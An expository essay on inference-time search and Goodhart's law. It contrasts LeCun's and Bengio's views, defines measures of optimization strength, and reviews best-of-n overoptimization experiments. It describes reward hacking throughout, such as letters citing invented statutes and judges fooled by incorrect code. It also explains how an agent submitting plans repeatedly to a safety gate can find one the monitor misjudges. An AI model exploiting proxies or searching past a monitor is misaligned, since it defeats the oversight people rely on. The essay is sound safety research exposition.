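# Optimization strength at inference time and Goodhart effects

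## Searching at inference time, and why LeCun and Bengio judge it differently

Inference-time search is a way to get better output from an AI system after training. The system produces several candidate answers or plans, a scoring procedure ranks them, and the system returns or carries out the one with the highest score. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Inference is when someone uses the model, and the parameters then normally stay fixed. Searching at inference therefore leaves the model unchanged and affects only which of its possible outputs is selected.

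A tenant whose heating has failed asks an AI assistant for a letter to the landlord. The assistant writes sixteen drafts, scores them and shows the tenant the highest-scoring one. The tenant wants a working boiler and preferably no quarrel, but no program can compute from a letter's text whether it will achieve either. So the assistant uses a score it can compute, called the *proxy*, such as a second model's estimate of how highly people would rate each letter. The *true reward*, or gold reward, is what people want or, in an experiment, the more trusted measure that stands for it. A *verifier* is a program or model that scores or accepts candidates, and developers call it a *reward model* when they train it on data such as human ratings. The letters the assistant would write without selection form the *base distribution*, in which most are ordinary, a few are excellent and a few are odd.

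Choosing among sixteen drafts will probably help the tenant, since the weak ones drop out. If the assistant writes a million, one of them may be a letter that raters would love at a glance but that does the tenant no good, perhaps because it confidently cites a housing statute that doesn't exist. If that letter outscores every honest one, the larger search returns it. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one when it becomes a target. Researchers call the resulting behaviour *specification gaming*, or reward hacking, in which an output satisfies the objective as written but defeats its purpose. *Optimization strength* is how far selection by the proxy moves outputs away from the base distribution. It is greater with a million drafts than with sixteen, but the number of drafts is only a crude gauge of it.

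Developers already build systems of this kind. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation between the two researchers, discusses large language models (systems that learn to predict the next word of a text) that write many candidate sequences. A separate neural network rates the sequences and picks one. LeCun calls this method "generate-and-select". Chess and Go programs use a similar method. One component proposes promising moves, another evaluates where they lead, and the program drops poor branches before their number grows too large.

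Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton for their work on deep learning. They draw opposite conclusions about what happens when this kind of search gets much stronger.

### LeCun's planner

LeCun wants AI systems to do much more searching at inference time, and he regards generate-and-select as a very primitive form of it. He left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, a Paris company that builds what he calls world models. He told a conference in June 2026 that such systems predict what happens next and use those predictions to choose the best actions, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026).

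A world model, as LeCun and Manyika discuss it, takes a state of the world and an action the system is considering, and predicts the next state. When run repeatedly, it predicts the result of a sequence of actions before any of them are taken. For planning, someone specifies the state they want, and an optimization procedure searches for actions that lead to it.

LeCun's name for the full design is objective-driven AI. It has a world model, a set of cost terms that score predicted outcomes, and an *actor*, the component that searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost. (A low cost plays the same role as a high proxy score.) Some cost terms measure how far the system is from finishing its task. Others are guardrails, which make dangerous outcomes expensive or rule them out. If the guardrails are cost terms too, the actor solves this problem at inference:

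choose actions a₁ … aₖ to minimize T(s₁ … sₖ) + G(s₁ … sₖ), where sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

Here f is the world model, s₀ is the present state, the other s terms are predicted states, T is the task cost and G is the guardrail cost. For a kitchen robot that has to move a pan of hot oil from the stove to the counter, T falls as the pan gets closer to the counter, and G rises sharply if the pan tilts or passes too near a person. The robot compares many possible movements in simulation and performs the one with the lowest cost.

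The design leaves the search method open. *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence*, a commentary on his architecture, lists tree search, which branches over possible next actions; beam search, which keeps only the best few partial plans at each step; and gradient-based optimization, which repeatedly makes small changes to a plan to better satisfy the system's objective. LeCun wants the search to run over abstract representations of the world rather than over words or pixels. He also wants the search to be layered, with lower layers making detailed short-range predictions and higher layers dropping detail to predict further ahead.

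LeCun bases his safety claim on this structure. In slides for a Harvard talk, LeCun (2024) calls for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning means further training on selected examples, and it is the main way developers teach language models to refuse dangerous requests. LeCun tells Manyika that no finite set of examples covers the possible prompts, though he is discussing wrong answers rather than dangerous ones. Developers fine-tune for common questions, but the model may still produce nonsense in response to the many rarer ones. An objective-driven system would instead score each plan against its guardrails when it is used, including in situations that nobody anticipated in training.

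LeCun repeated the argument in Seoul on 12 October 2026. According to the Chinese financial news site 金融界, in *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), he granted that users can "jailbreak" present language models with well-chosen prompts and that fine-tuning alone can hardly constrain them fully. He expected future goal-directed systems to assess safety constraints before they act. He conceded that this isn't simple to build but said engineering can solve the problem. A Korean report of the same event, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026), quotes him as saying that developers can fine-tune language models, too, against dangerous answers. The two accounts are consistent if he meant that fine-tuning helps but checking every plan would help more.

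If the guardrail cost G is one term in a sum, a large enough reduction in the task cost T can outweigh it, and the plan with the lowest total cost may break a guardrail. Engineers can avoid this by making the guardrail a hard constraint, so that the actor discards any plan that violates it. But the actor still judges violations by predicted states and a written or learned definition of harm. An unsafe plan can pass if the world model f mispredicts its result or the definition has a gap. The design therefore ensures low cost according to G and f, and whether that amounts to safety depends on how good G and f are.

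### Bengio's argument from Goodhart's law

That dependence worries Bengio. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two correlated objectives, A and B. A is the true reward, which is what people want and find hard to formalize. B is the proxy, the practical approximation that they give to the machine. Optimizing B improves A at first. Beyond a certain level of optimization, the correlation breaks down, and A gets worse while B continues to improve. Researchers call this range *overoptimization*. The paper concludes that "increased optimization power amplifies the risks of misalignment", where misalignment means a mismatch between what a system pursues and what people intend.

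The paper illustrates the point with an admittedly apocryphal story about a nail factory. When the factory has a quota for the number of nails, it makes huge quantities of tiny, useless ones. When the quota changes to weight, it makes a few enormous nails that are just as useless. In a more drastic example, an AI system whose goal is to reduce the prevalence of deadly diseases could bring it to zero by eliminating all life.

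Bengio and colleagues make their case without equations, and the argument as they state it gives no way to predict where A starts to fall for a particular B, or to tell whether a good enough B would push that point beyond any search people could feasibly run. They compare the effect to overfitting, in which a model matches its training data ever more closely and does worse on new data. In this comparison, B is performance on the training set and A is performance in new situations. The comparison also suggests that the effect may be manageable, since engineers routinely control overfitting by holding back some data as a test and stopping training when the test results get worse.

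Bengio and his co-authors anticipate a reply LeCun could make, that guardrails exist to stop the tiny nails. They say that nobody knows how to write a function that perfectly separates right from wrong, and that a small ambiguity in safety instructions could grow into a serious failure when a system has a lot of computation for devising plans. They also expect the safety goal to conflict with the main goal, so a planner could gain from any loophole in the safety goal. They compare this to a corporation that is supposed to maximize profit within the law. With a large team of lawyers, it can find legal ways to avoid tax that no legislator intended. In LeCun's notation, profit is T and the law is G, and hiring more lawyers corresponds to searching harder.

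I think the analogy is good, but it also shows the limits of the worry, because most companies pay a good deal of tax and imperfect law still constrains them.

The paper attributes the growth in risk largely to the computation used to find plans or learn to plan. This includes computation during both training and inference, but the argument applies especially strongly to inference, because an operator can multiply the search a finished model does just by paying for more computation.

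Bengio and colleagues therefore propose that the risk of losing control of a system should decrease as its capabilities and computing power increase. A planner that follows the A and B pattern fails this requirement once it passes the turning point. Their alternative, Scientist AI, combines a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that answers questions with probabilities. It isn't meant to pursue any goal in the world. Extra computation should bring its answers closer to the probabilities that the evidence supports, and people could use it for research or as a guardrail on other systems. As a guardrail, it treats uncertainty conservatively instead of relying on a single score. It estimates the probability that a proposed action would violate any plausible reading of the safety rules, and blocks the action if that probability exceeds a threshold.

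LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded, developed the idea further in 2026. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, traces the danger to "learned implicit agency", goal-directed behaviour that designers never specified and may be unable to detect. The paper proposes a Predictor that estimates the probability that statements are true and has no stake in the effects of its predictions. To achieve this, it rules out any training loop in which the consequences of the Predictor's deployed answers shape its later versions. When a task needs agency, the designers put it in explicit code that people can audit, and the Predictor acts as a gate on that code. Bengio's 2026 conference talk, *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI*, likewise proposed using such systems as monitors that reject dangerous inputs or outputs of untrusted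 agents.

### The exact disagreement

LeCun's and Bengio's designs both contain a world model. Both researchers doubt that fine-tuning can make a language model reliably safe, and both would rather have goals written down where engineers can inspect them. Bengio doesn't reject every planner. The 2025 paper lists short planning horizons and a narrow scope of action among the ways to make agents less dangerous.

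LeCun and Bengio disagree about what happens when a system optimizes an explicit objective at inference time. LeCun thinks the objective lets designers control the system, because it selects only plans that score well on terms they chose. Bengio thinks optimization magnifies small errors in those terms, because a strong search selects plans that score well because of the errors.

Suppose a guardrail wrongly passes one dangerous plan in every 10,000 plans that a system generates. A search through ten plans has about a 0.1% chance of meeting such a plan, while a search through a million meets about a hundred. If those plans also score better on the planner's objective than the safe ones, say because the robot saves time by cutting through a crowded corner of the kitchen, the planner will almost certainly pick one of them in the larger search. If they score no better than the rest, the chance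 of picking one stays at about one in 10,000, however many plans the system searches. Bengio's argument therefore depends on guardrail errors giving dangerous plans an advantage, while LeCun's depends on those errors being very rare or giving no advantage, up to the strength of search that the system uses.

LeCun and Bengio also treat uncertainty differently. In the conversation with Manyika, LeCun says that a system that can't predict an action's outcome should take the action, observe the result and correct its model. He is talking there about curiosity and experiment, not about dangerous tasks such as a robot handling hot oil. Still, Bengio is inclined to have the system hold back when it is unsure what people want or what will happen.

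An agent that submits plans to Bengio's gate until the Predictor approves one is searching against the Predictor, and with enough attempts it may find a plan that the Predictor misjudges. A Predictor without goals has no interest of its own in the outcome, which removes one source of danger, but its mistakes can still matter if something else optimizes against them. The strength of the search outside the gate therefore matters for safety in Bengio's design as well as in LeCun's.

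## What optimization strength is and how to measure it

A search can exploit a flaw in a guardrail only if it is strong enough to find it, so we need a measure of strength to assess the dispute between LeCun and Bengio. At least three measures quantify how far selection moves a system's outputs from the base distribution. They often agree, but one can be close to zero while another is huge.

### Bits, factors and KL divergence

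In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, measured an optimizer by the size of the target it hits. If a share s of all outcomes rank at least as high in the optimizer's preferences as the one it reached, its optimization power is log₂(1/s) bits, so each additional bit halves s. Yudkowsky weighted outcomes by how likely each would be with no optimizer around. For inference-time search, the base distribution can supply the weights and the proxy can supply the ranking. If one in 32 of the letters that the tenant's assistant would write scores at least as high as the one it returned, the returned letter represents 5 bits of optimization.

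This score is for a single result, so it includes luck. A letter written with no selection has a 50% chance of ranking in the top half and scoring at least one bit, and such letters average about 1.4 bits.

The other two measures describe the method. Let p(y) be the probability that the base distribution produces an output y, and q(y) the probability that the system returns y after selection. The ratio q(y)/p(y) is the factor by which selection makes y more likely, and its largest value over all outputs is a measure of strength. If that value is 16, a bad letter that the base distribution produces once in 10,000 tries can't turn up more than 16 times in 10,000 after selection, however well it scores.

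KL divergence is an average of the same ratios on a logarithmic scale, taken over the outputs that the system returns:

KL = Σ q(y) ln [q(y)/p(y)]

KL is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. A 2022 OpenAI post on Goodhart's law uses it to measure how much optimization a method has done. KL averages the logarithm of the factor by which the method changes each output's probability, so it can't exceed the logarithm of the largest factor, but it can be far smaller. If a method raises one output's probability from one in a million to one in a hundred and leaves the proportions among the others unchanged, the largest factor is 10,000 but KL is only about 0.08 nats. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) warn in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that a tiny, well-targeted change can substantially alter a model's behaviour while KL stays small.

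The bits measure also has a flaw. It depends only on how outcomes rank, so it can miss how extreme the system's actions were. A reader commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI system whose only goal is that a certain coin not come up heads on its next flip. About half of all outcomes satisfy that goal, so success counts as roughly one bit, even if the system vaporizes the coin and then builds a vast structure around the sun to power its checks that the coin is gone. KL measured over plans would be very large here, because such a plan would be extremely rare among ordinary ones.

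All three measures agree when a system keeps drawing candidates until one passes a fixed test. An agent that submits plans to Bengio's gate until the Predictor approves one is doing this, provided it doesn't learn from the refusals. If the gate approves a share w of the agent's plans, every approvable plan becomes 1/w times as likely, and the probability of every other plan drops to zero. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that the KL is exactly ln(1/w). If a gate approves one plan in 1,000, the strength of the agent's search is therefore about 10 bits, or 6.9 nats. Any dangerous plan that the Predictor wrongly approves also becomes 1,000 times as likely, so if such plans are one in a million of the agent's proposals, they are one in a thousand of the approved plans. Making a gate stricter increases the selection against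 it, which is worthwhile only if the gate rejects a larger share of dangerous plans than of safe ones.

### The formula for best-of-n sampling

The tenant's assistant, which returns the highest-scoring of its n drafts, uses *best-of-n sampling*. This method increases the probability of any letter by a factor of at most n. The assistant can return a letter only if it is among the n drafts, and the chance of that is at most n times the chance of writing it in one try. A rare letter that outscores every other becomes nearly n times as likely, because the assistant returns it whenever it appears.

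Most letters do much worse. If we rank the letters in the base distribution by proxy score, we can write u for the share of letters that a given letter beats, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. That letter wins if the other n − 1 drafts all score lower, which happens with probability uⁿ⁻¹. Any of the n drafts could be the winner, so selection multiplies the letter's probability by nuⁿ⁻¹. With 16 drafts, a letter near the very top becomes almost 16 times as likely, while one in the middle of the ranking becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

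KL is the average logarithm of this factor over the letters the assistant returns, which is ln n plus n − 1 times the average of ln u. For the best of n draws, the average of ln u is −1/n. So:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

| Candidates (n) | Log of the largest factor, in bits | KL, in nats | KL, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 1.84 | 2.65 |
| 64 | 6.0 | 3.17 | 4.58 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.91 | 8.52 |
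| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 12.82 | 18.49 |

Going from sixteen drafts to a million takes 62,500 times as much compute and increases the KL sevenfold. Because the KL grows so slowly, OpenAI concludes that best-of-n is suitable only for small amounts of optimization.

The formula is exact when scores never tie and no single output has a noticeable probability, as with outputs on a continuous scale. A language model has a finite set of possible answers, and Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula is then only an upper bound, though researchers had used it as an equality for years. The error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely output. If no letter has more than a one-in-a-billion chance, the formula for a thousand drafts is off by at most 0.002 nats.

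The formula's error can be large when answers are short. In the paper's simplest example, a model outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and a scorer rates 1 higher. Once the search reliably finds a 1, adding candidates changes nothing, so the true KL never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. But the formula gives 3.17 nats for 64 candidates and keeps growing. When the researchers asked Gemma, a Google language model with nine billion parameters, for the capital of France, the formula was also well above the true value, already at about 20 candidates.

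Another of their examples is more worrying for safety. A model has five possible outputs, and the highest-scoring one has a probability of one in 10,000. As n rises, KL soon levels off at about 1.4 nats, because the search keeps returning the best of the four common outputs. At around 10,000 candidates, the search starts to find the rare one, and KL climbs again toward 9.2 nats. An engineer who tested this system with 100 candidates would see the rare output in about 1% of runs, and could easily conclude that further search makes no difference.

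### Selection at every step

Many systems select among partial answers rather than complete ones. They generate several short continuations, keep the one with the highest score and repeat from there. This simple form of tree search applies much stronger optimization than its number of candidates suggests.

Suppose an answer consists of 24 segments. If the assistant writes 16 complete answers and picks one, selection can raise an answer's probability by a factor of at most 16, or 4 bits. If it instead picks one of 16 continuations for each segment, each choice can make a segment up to 16 times as likely, given the text so far. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these conditional probabilities, so the factors multiply and the limit becomes 16²⁴, or 96 bits. Best-of-n on complete answers would need about 8 × 10²⁸ candidates to have the same limit.

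Both procedures write 384 segments. The stepwise one makes more calls to the scorer, but the cost of writing the text is the same.

The 96 bits is a limit on the largest factor, and KL is lower. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL of stepwise selection is at most the number of steps times the best-of-n value for one step. Here that bound is 24 × 1.84, or about 44 nats (64 bits). They also report that stepwise selection generally reaches a similar tradeoff between reward and KL with about a tenth as many candidates per choice.

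Neither figure measures how high the finished answer scores. Stepwise selection needs a scorer that can judge fragments, and a letter built by choosing the most promising sentence at each step may still read badly as a whole. The search would then have moved far from the base distribution without producing a letter that ranks very high among complete letters.

### Computation, capability and length

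The 384 segments show that computation is a poor guide to strength, and a useless scorer shows it more plainly. If the assistant writes a billion letters, attaches a fresh random number to each, and picks the letter with the highest number, the result is just a random letter, so KL is zero despite all that computation.

If the scorer instead computes a fixed but meaningless function of the text, such as a checksum, the search strongly favours letters with high checksums. KL rises as the formula predicts, although there is no reason to expect those letters to be better or worse for the tenant. Gao and colleagues point out that changes unrelated to a reward can increase KL without increasing either the proxy or the true reward. An engineer who sees a large KL therefore knows that the outputs have shifted, but still has to find out what shifted them.

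Optimization strength also differs from capability. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared two tasks that each require a string of ten million bits. In one, all the bits must be the same. In the other, the string must play as a pleasant song when opened as an MP3 file. Only two strings satisfy the first task, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code can do it. Far more strings satisfy the second, so success is worth fewer bits, though most people would call it the harder task. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because people immediately think of a short program for it. For someone trying strings at random, with a tester that reveals nothing about the rule, it would be harder than the second. I find the reply convincing as a defence of the measure, but it also implies that bits of optimization don't track how clever a system is.

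A trained policy (a rule, often a neural network, that turns a situation directly into an action or answer) can be strongly optimized without doing any search. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model toward outputs that score well, and afterwards the model produces such outputs on its first try. In tasks such as summarization, OpenAI typically reached about 10 nats of KL divergence this way before the true reward began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 candidates to reach the same KL. The policy's optimization strength is high measured from the model before reinforcement learning, but zero measured from its own ordinary outputs. Both figures are correct, so a safety claim has to specify which starting point it uses.

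Yudkowsky wrote that the programmers of Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, did their optimization once, while the program has to optimize again in every game. A developer can also move optimization from inference to training by training a policy to imitate the results of a search. When a system searches on top of a trained policy, the largest possible increase in an output's probability is the product of the largest factors from training and from search. If training made some output 1,000 times as likely, best-of-16 could make it up to 16,000 times as likely as it was before training.

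Nats from different methods are not interchangeable, though, so they shouldn't be added together. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable effect, and they advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimization across methods. They suggest the proxy score as another measure, since the two methods look more alike when plotted against it.

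Long reasoning is harder to classify. Some language models write a chain of thought, or intermediate reasoning, before they answer, with no list of candidates and no explicit score. Suppose a model gets a sum right 1% of the time when it answers at once and 99% of the time after working through it. The two distributions of answers are about 4.5 nats apart, roughly the distance that best-of-250 would produce. If the model just did the arithmetic, it didn't use a proxy to select an answer, and the shift is better described as capability. If it drafted several answers in its reasoning and kept the one it thought most likely to impress a grader, it was searching, and the proxy was its own guess about the grader. Both cases could use the same number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

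Gradient-based planning has no obvious base distribution. LeCun's kitchen robot might start with one rough movement and repeatedly adjust it to lower the predicted cost, so there are no candidates to count. If the procedure always ends at the same plan, the KL divergence from any smooth distribution over possible movements is infinite, so it isn't a useful measure here.

The bits measure still works if someone chooses a comparison. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of proposals for measuring optimization, uses a default distribution, which can represent what would happen if the agent did nothing or took some default action. For the robot, engineers could use random arm movements or movements recorded from human cooks. Nearly all random movements spill the oil, so even a clumsy safe plan might be one in a billion, or 30 bits. Compared with the cooks' movements, the same plan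 might be worth one bit. A promise to keep a planner below 10 bits therefore means very little unless the designer names the comparison. The engineers could estimate the figure by scoring a million comparison movements and counting how many do as well as the robot's plan. If none does, the plan is probably worth at least 18 bits, but the engineers can't tell from the sample how much more.

### Equal strength, different proxies

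Even with an agreed base distribution, optimization strength doesn't determine harm. Suppose one in 1,000 of the assistant's letters cites an invented housing statute. One reward model ranks those letters below all the others, and another ranks them above all the others. Best-of-1,000 sampling has a KL of 5.91 nats with either model, but the tenant will practically never receive such a letter with the first and has a 63% chance of receiving one with the second.

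*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proves that as best-of-n gets stronger, the true reward can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. The KL formula is the same in all four cases.

A cap on KL has the same limitation. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* analyses systems that are penalized for moving away from the base distribution. If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme overestimates are relatively common, a system can achieve an arbitrarily high proxy score with almost no gain in true reward over the base. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, optimization under this kind of penalty improves the true reward, and a weak enough penalty allows arbitrarily large improvements.

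## Best-of-n sampling: what happens as candidates are added

Best-of-n sampling suits experiments on Goodhart's law because the experimenter chooses n and can use the KL formula to calculate the strength of the search from it. But finding the point where extra candidates start to do harm also requires a true reward for every selected answer. Human raters are expensive, and one curve needs judgements on many thousands of answers. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human raters, and several later experiments use the same design.

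### A large reward model in place of human raters

The large model, which has six billion parameters, is the *gold* model, and its score is defined as the true reward. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the gold model's scores determined which answer in each pair was better. Gao and colleagues trained proxies with three million to three billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. The training data include only which answer was better, not the gold scores.

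The researchers then ran best-of-n with each proxy and looked up the gold scores of the winners. The proxy score kept rising with n. The gold score rose at first, flattened and then fell. Its average fits a simple curve:

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

R is the gain in gold score over unselected answers, in standard deviations. The coefficient α sets how steeply the gain rises at the start, and β sets how fast further selection erodes it. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, where R = α²/4β. Gao and colleagues chose this form after looking at searches of up to 1,000 candidates, or about 6 nats. They then tested the formula on new data from a search of up to 60,000 candidates, about 10 nats, and it predicted the gold scores well.

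The curve averages over many questions, and the results for a single question can be quite different. One question in the experiment was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the highest-scoring of ten answers was the correct one, a sponge. The highest-scoring of 100 was a rambling sentence about tornadoes. Its proxy score was much higher than the sponge answer's (0.90 against 0.23), but its gold score was much lower (−0.34 against 0.48).

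Larger proxies reached higher gold scores, and β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons made a large difference, but training on the same comparisons four times had no effect.

A language model with six billion parameters gained less from selection than the smaller one, since its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. The larger model therefore didn't exploit the proxy any sooner, although the researchers tried only two sizes.

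Gao and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train the language model against the proxies. Those results fit the curve R(d) = d(α − β log d), with its own values of α and β. Per unit of KL, best-of-n improves the gold score faster than reinforcement learning does, and also overoptimizes faster. When the gold score is plotted against the proxy score instead, reinforcement learning reaches the higher peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same logarithmic curve for methods that train a model on preferences without a separate reward model. It measures quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's output.

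### A worked example

Suppose the tenant's assistant uses a proxy with α = 0.6 and β = 0.12. (These values are illustrative, not Gao's.) For 64 letters the KL is 3.17 nats, so d is 1.78 and the gain is 1.78 × (0.6 − 0.12 × 1.78), or 0.69 standard deviations. The same calculation for other values of n gives:

| Letters (n) | KL, in nats | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
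| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.59 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.69 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.70 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.58 | 0.61 |

The average gain to the tenant peaks at about 1,400 letters, but 64 letters already bring 92% of that gain. The decline after the peak is slow. A million letters help the tenant about as much as nineteen would, and the gain doesn't vanish until the assistant writes roughly 200 billion. On a curve like this one, too much search mostly wastes computation. At any practical n, the chosen letter is still better on average than an unselected one, although a few of the chosen letters can be terrible.

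Bengio's argument leaves open whether a good enough proxy could push the turning point beyond any feasible search. In the example, if β halves to 0.06 and α stays the same, the peak moves from d = 2.5 to d = 5. KL is the square of d, so it quadruples to 25 nats, and the peak moves from 1,400 letters to about 200 billion. According to the formula, a moderate improvement in the proxy can put overoptimization out of reach of best-of-n. That is a long extrapolation, since Gao and colleagues tested the formula only up to 10 nats.

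### Noisy labels, ensembles and more data

Gao's labels were consistent, because the answer with the higher gold score was always labeled as better. Human raters typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time. To imitate this disagreement, Coste, Anwar and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels in some of their experiments in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). Their gold model had seven billion parameters and was trained on human preferences, while their proxies had up to 1.3 billion parameters. They searched through up to 12,500 candidates (8.4 nats).

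They also replaced the single proxy with an ensemble of five, trained on the same data with different random seeds. They compared three ways to combine the scores, using the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance. Suppose four proxies score the tenant's letter with the invented statute 0 and the fifth scores it 10, while all five score an honest letter 1.5. Averaging picks the bad letter, 2 to 1.5. Taking the lowest score picks the honest letter, 1.5 to 0. The variance penalty also picks the honest letter, 1.5 to −6, at the setting that worked best in the experiments.

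Averaging led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy, but the other two rules showed none in best-of-n, with or without noise. At 12,500 candidates, ensembles scored up to about 30% higher than single proxies when labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. This is strong evidence that much of what best-of-n exploits is specific to one training run. It is weaker evidence about errors that all five proxies share, which none of these rules would catch. Shared errors are quite likely because all five proxies were built from the same pretrained model and trained on the same comparisons.

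In experiments, Khalaf and colleagues found that the true reward could fall as n increased, even with clean labels. Noisy labels and smaller training sets made the fall more pronounced, and with some proxies the true reward fell from the first increase in n.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran the largest recent version of the experiment in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studying the effect of the amount of training data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached at any n. This peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The trend also held when they relabelled the data with realistic noise, which flipped about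 a third of the labels.

If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), doubling it would require raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The experiment can't establish the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, log M fit almost as well, and statistical tests couldn't distinguish the two. But both formulas imply steeply diminishing returns, and formulas in which the gain grows linearly with M or √M fit far worse.

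Aouad and colleagues also derive the pattern from a simplified model, in which the gold scores of possible answers follow a bell curve. In that model the gain can't exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of gold scores, K is the KL divergence in nats and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. While K is the smaller of the two terms, harder search raises the limit. Once K passes the logarithm, the comparisons don't contain enough information to support any further gain. If pM is 3,000, its logarithm is about 8 nats, which corresponds to best-of-8,000. The formula is a ceiling on the gain, so by itself it implies that the benefits run out, and a fall in true reward needs a proxy with worse flaws than a shortage of data.

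### Checking winners against correct answers

An obvious objection to this line of work is that the gold standard is itself a model. In Gao's riddle, the answer the proxy scored highest among 30,000 candidates was a pothole. The gold model gave it 0.55, higher than the sponge, so the "true" reward rose even though the answer got worse.

The bias could make the experiments understate or overstate overoptimization. Proxies and gold models are often similar networks with similar training, so they may share mistakes, and the experiments would then understate it. Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer, and say their design leaves out any gap between the labels and what people intend. But a strong search turns up strange answers, which a gold model can misjudge too, so part of the measured decline might be an artefact. Researchers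 can find out by using tasks in which a program can check the answer.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested best-of-n sampling on reasoning problems in *From Curiosity to Caution*. A three-billion-parameter Llama model wrote up to 512 solutions to each problem, a reward model picked one, and they checked whether its final answer was correct. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 candidates. It fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on harder mathematics problems, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

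These declines can't be artefacts of a gold model. Sampling 512 candidates amounts to only about 5.2 nats of KL divergence. The reward model used for these figures was small and dated from 2023. Yu and colleagues tried two newer reward models of similar size on GSM8K, and both showed the same rise and fall, with lower performance. These results don't show how a reward model a hundred times larger would perform.

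*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) compared a learned verifier with one that runs the candidate. In its first test bed, which is very small, a hidden program chains four operations from a list of six, such as adding one, doubling and squaring. A candidate program's true reward is the share of eight test inputs for which it gives the right output, and the execution verifier computes that share. The learned verifier scores a candidate without running it, using a linear regression on the program's length and how often each operation and each adjacent pair of operations occurs. The regression was fitted to 1,000 labelled programs for each task.

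A single random candidate gets an average reward of 0.079. With the execution verifier, the reward climbs steadily to 0.83 at 2,048 candidates. With the learned verifier, the reward peaks near 512 candidates and falls to 0.10 at 2,048, while the verifier's score keeps rising. Both use candidates from the same source, so the entire difference is due to the verifier.

Reddy M and Karmakar also ran a larger version of the experiment, with ten operations and about ten billion possible programs. They wrote down their predictions beforehand, including that true reward would collapse under the weak verifier. It did not. It peaked at 0.191 with 256 candidates and was 0.184 with 4,096, a difference small enough to be chance. Under a stronger learned verifier, which used 359 features of each program, true reward kept improving up to 4,096 candidates, where it reached 0.357. The dramatic fall therefore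 seems specific to the small test bed, at least at these search strengths.

Both learned verifiers still fell further behind the execution verifier as n grew. Both started at 94% of the reward obtained with execution, but at 4,096 candidates the weak one obtained about 32% and the strong one about 59%. The true reward can still rise while this ratio falls, but the learned verifier gains proportionally less from the extra candidates than the execution verifier does.

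They then tested real language models, having Claude Haiku 4.5 write at least 32 Python programs for each of a set of standard coding problems. A judge model scored the programs by reading them, and the problems' unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's output) determined the true reward. When Haiku was its own judge, the selected programs earned 84% of the reward available from running the tests with two candidates, and 73% with 32. With a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share fell only from 86% to 82%, which could be chance.

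The same data show that a program can fool the judge without being written to do so. On 13% of the problems where candidates differed in quality, the ordinary samples included a program that the weak judge scored at 0.8 or more and the tests scored at 0.2 or less. A search that picks the program the judge scores highest can select one of these by accident. The researchers also asked a model to write deceptive code, but this worked much less well, partly because most of the supposedly deceptive code turned out to be correct.

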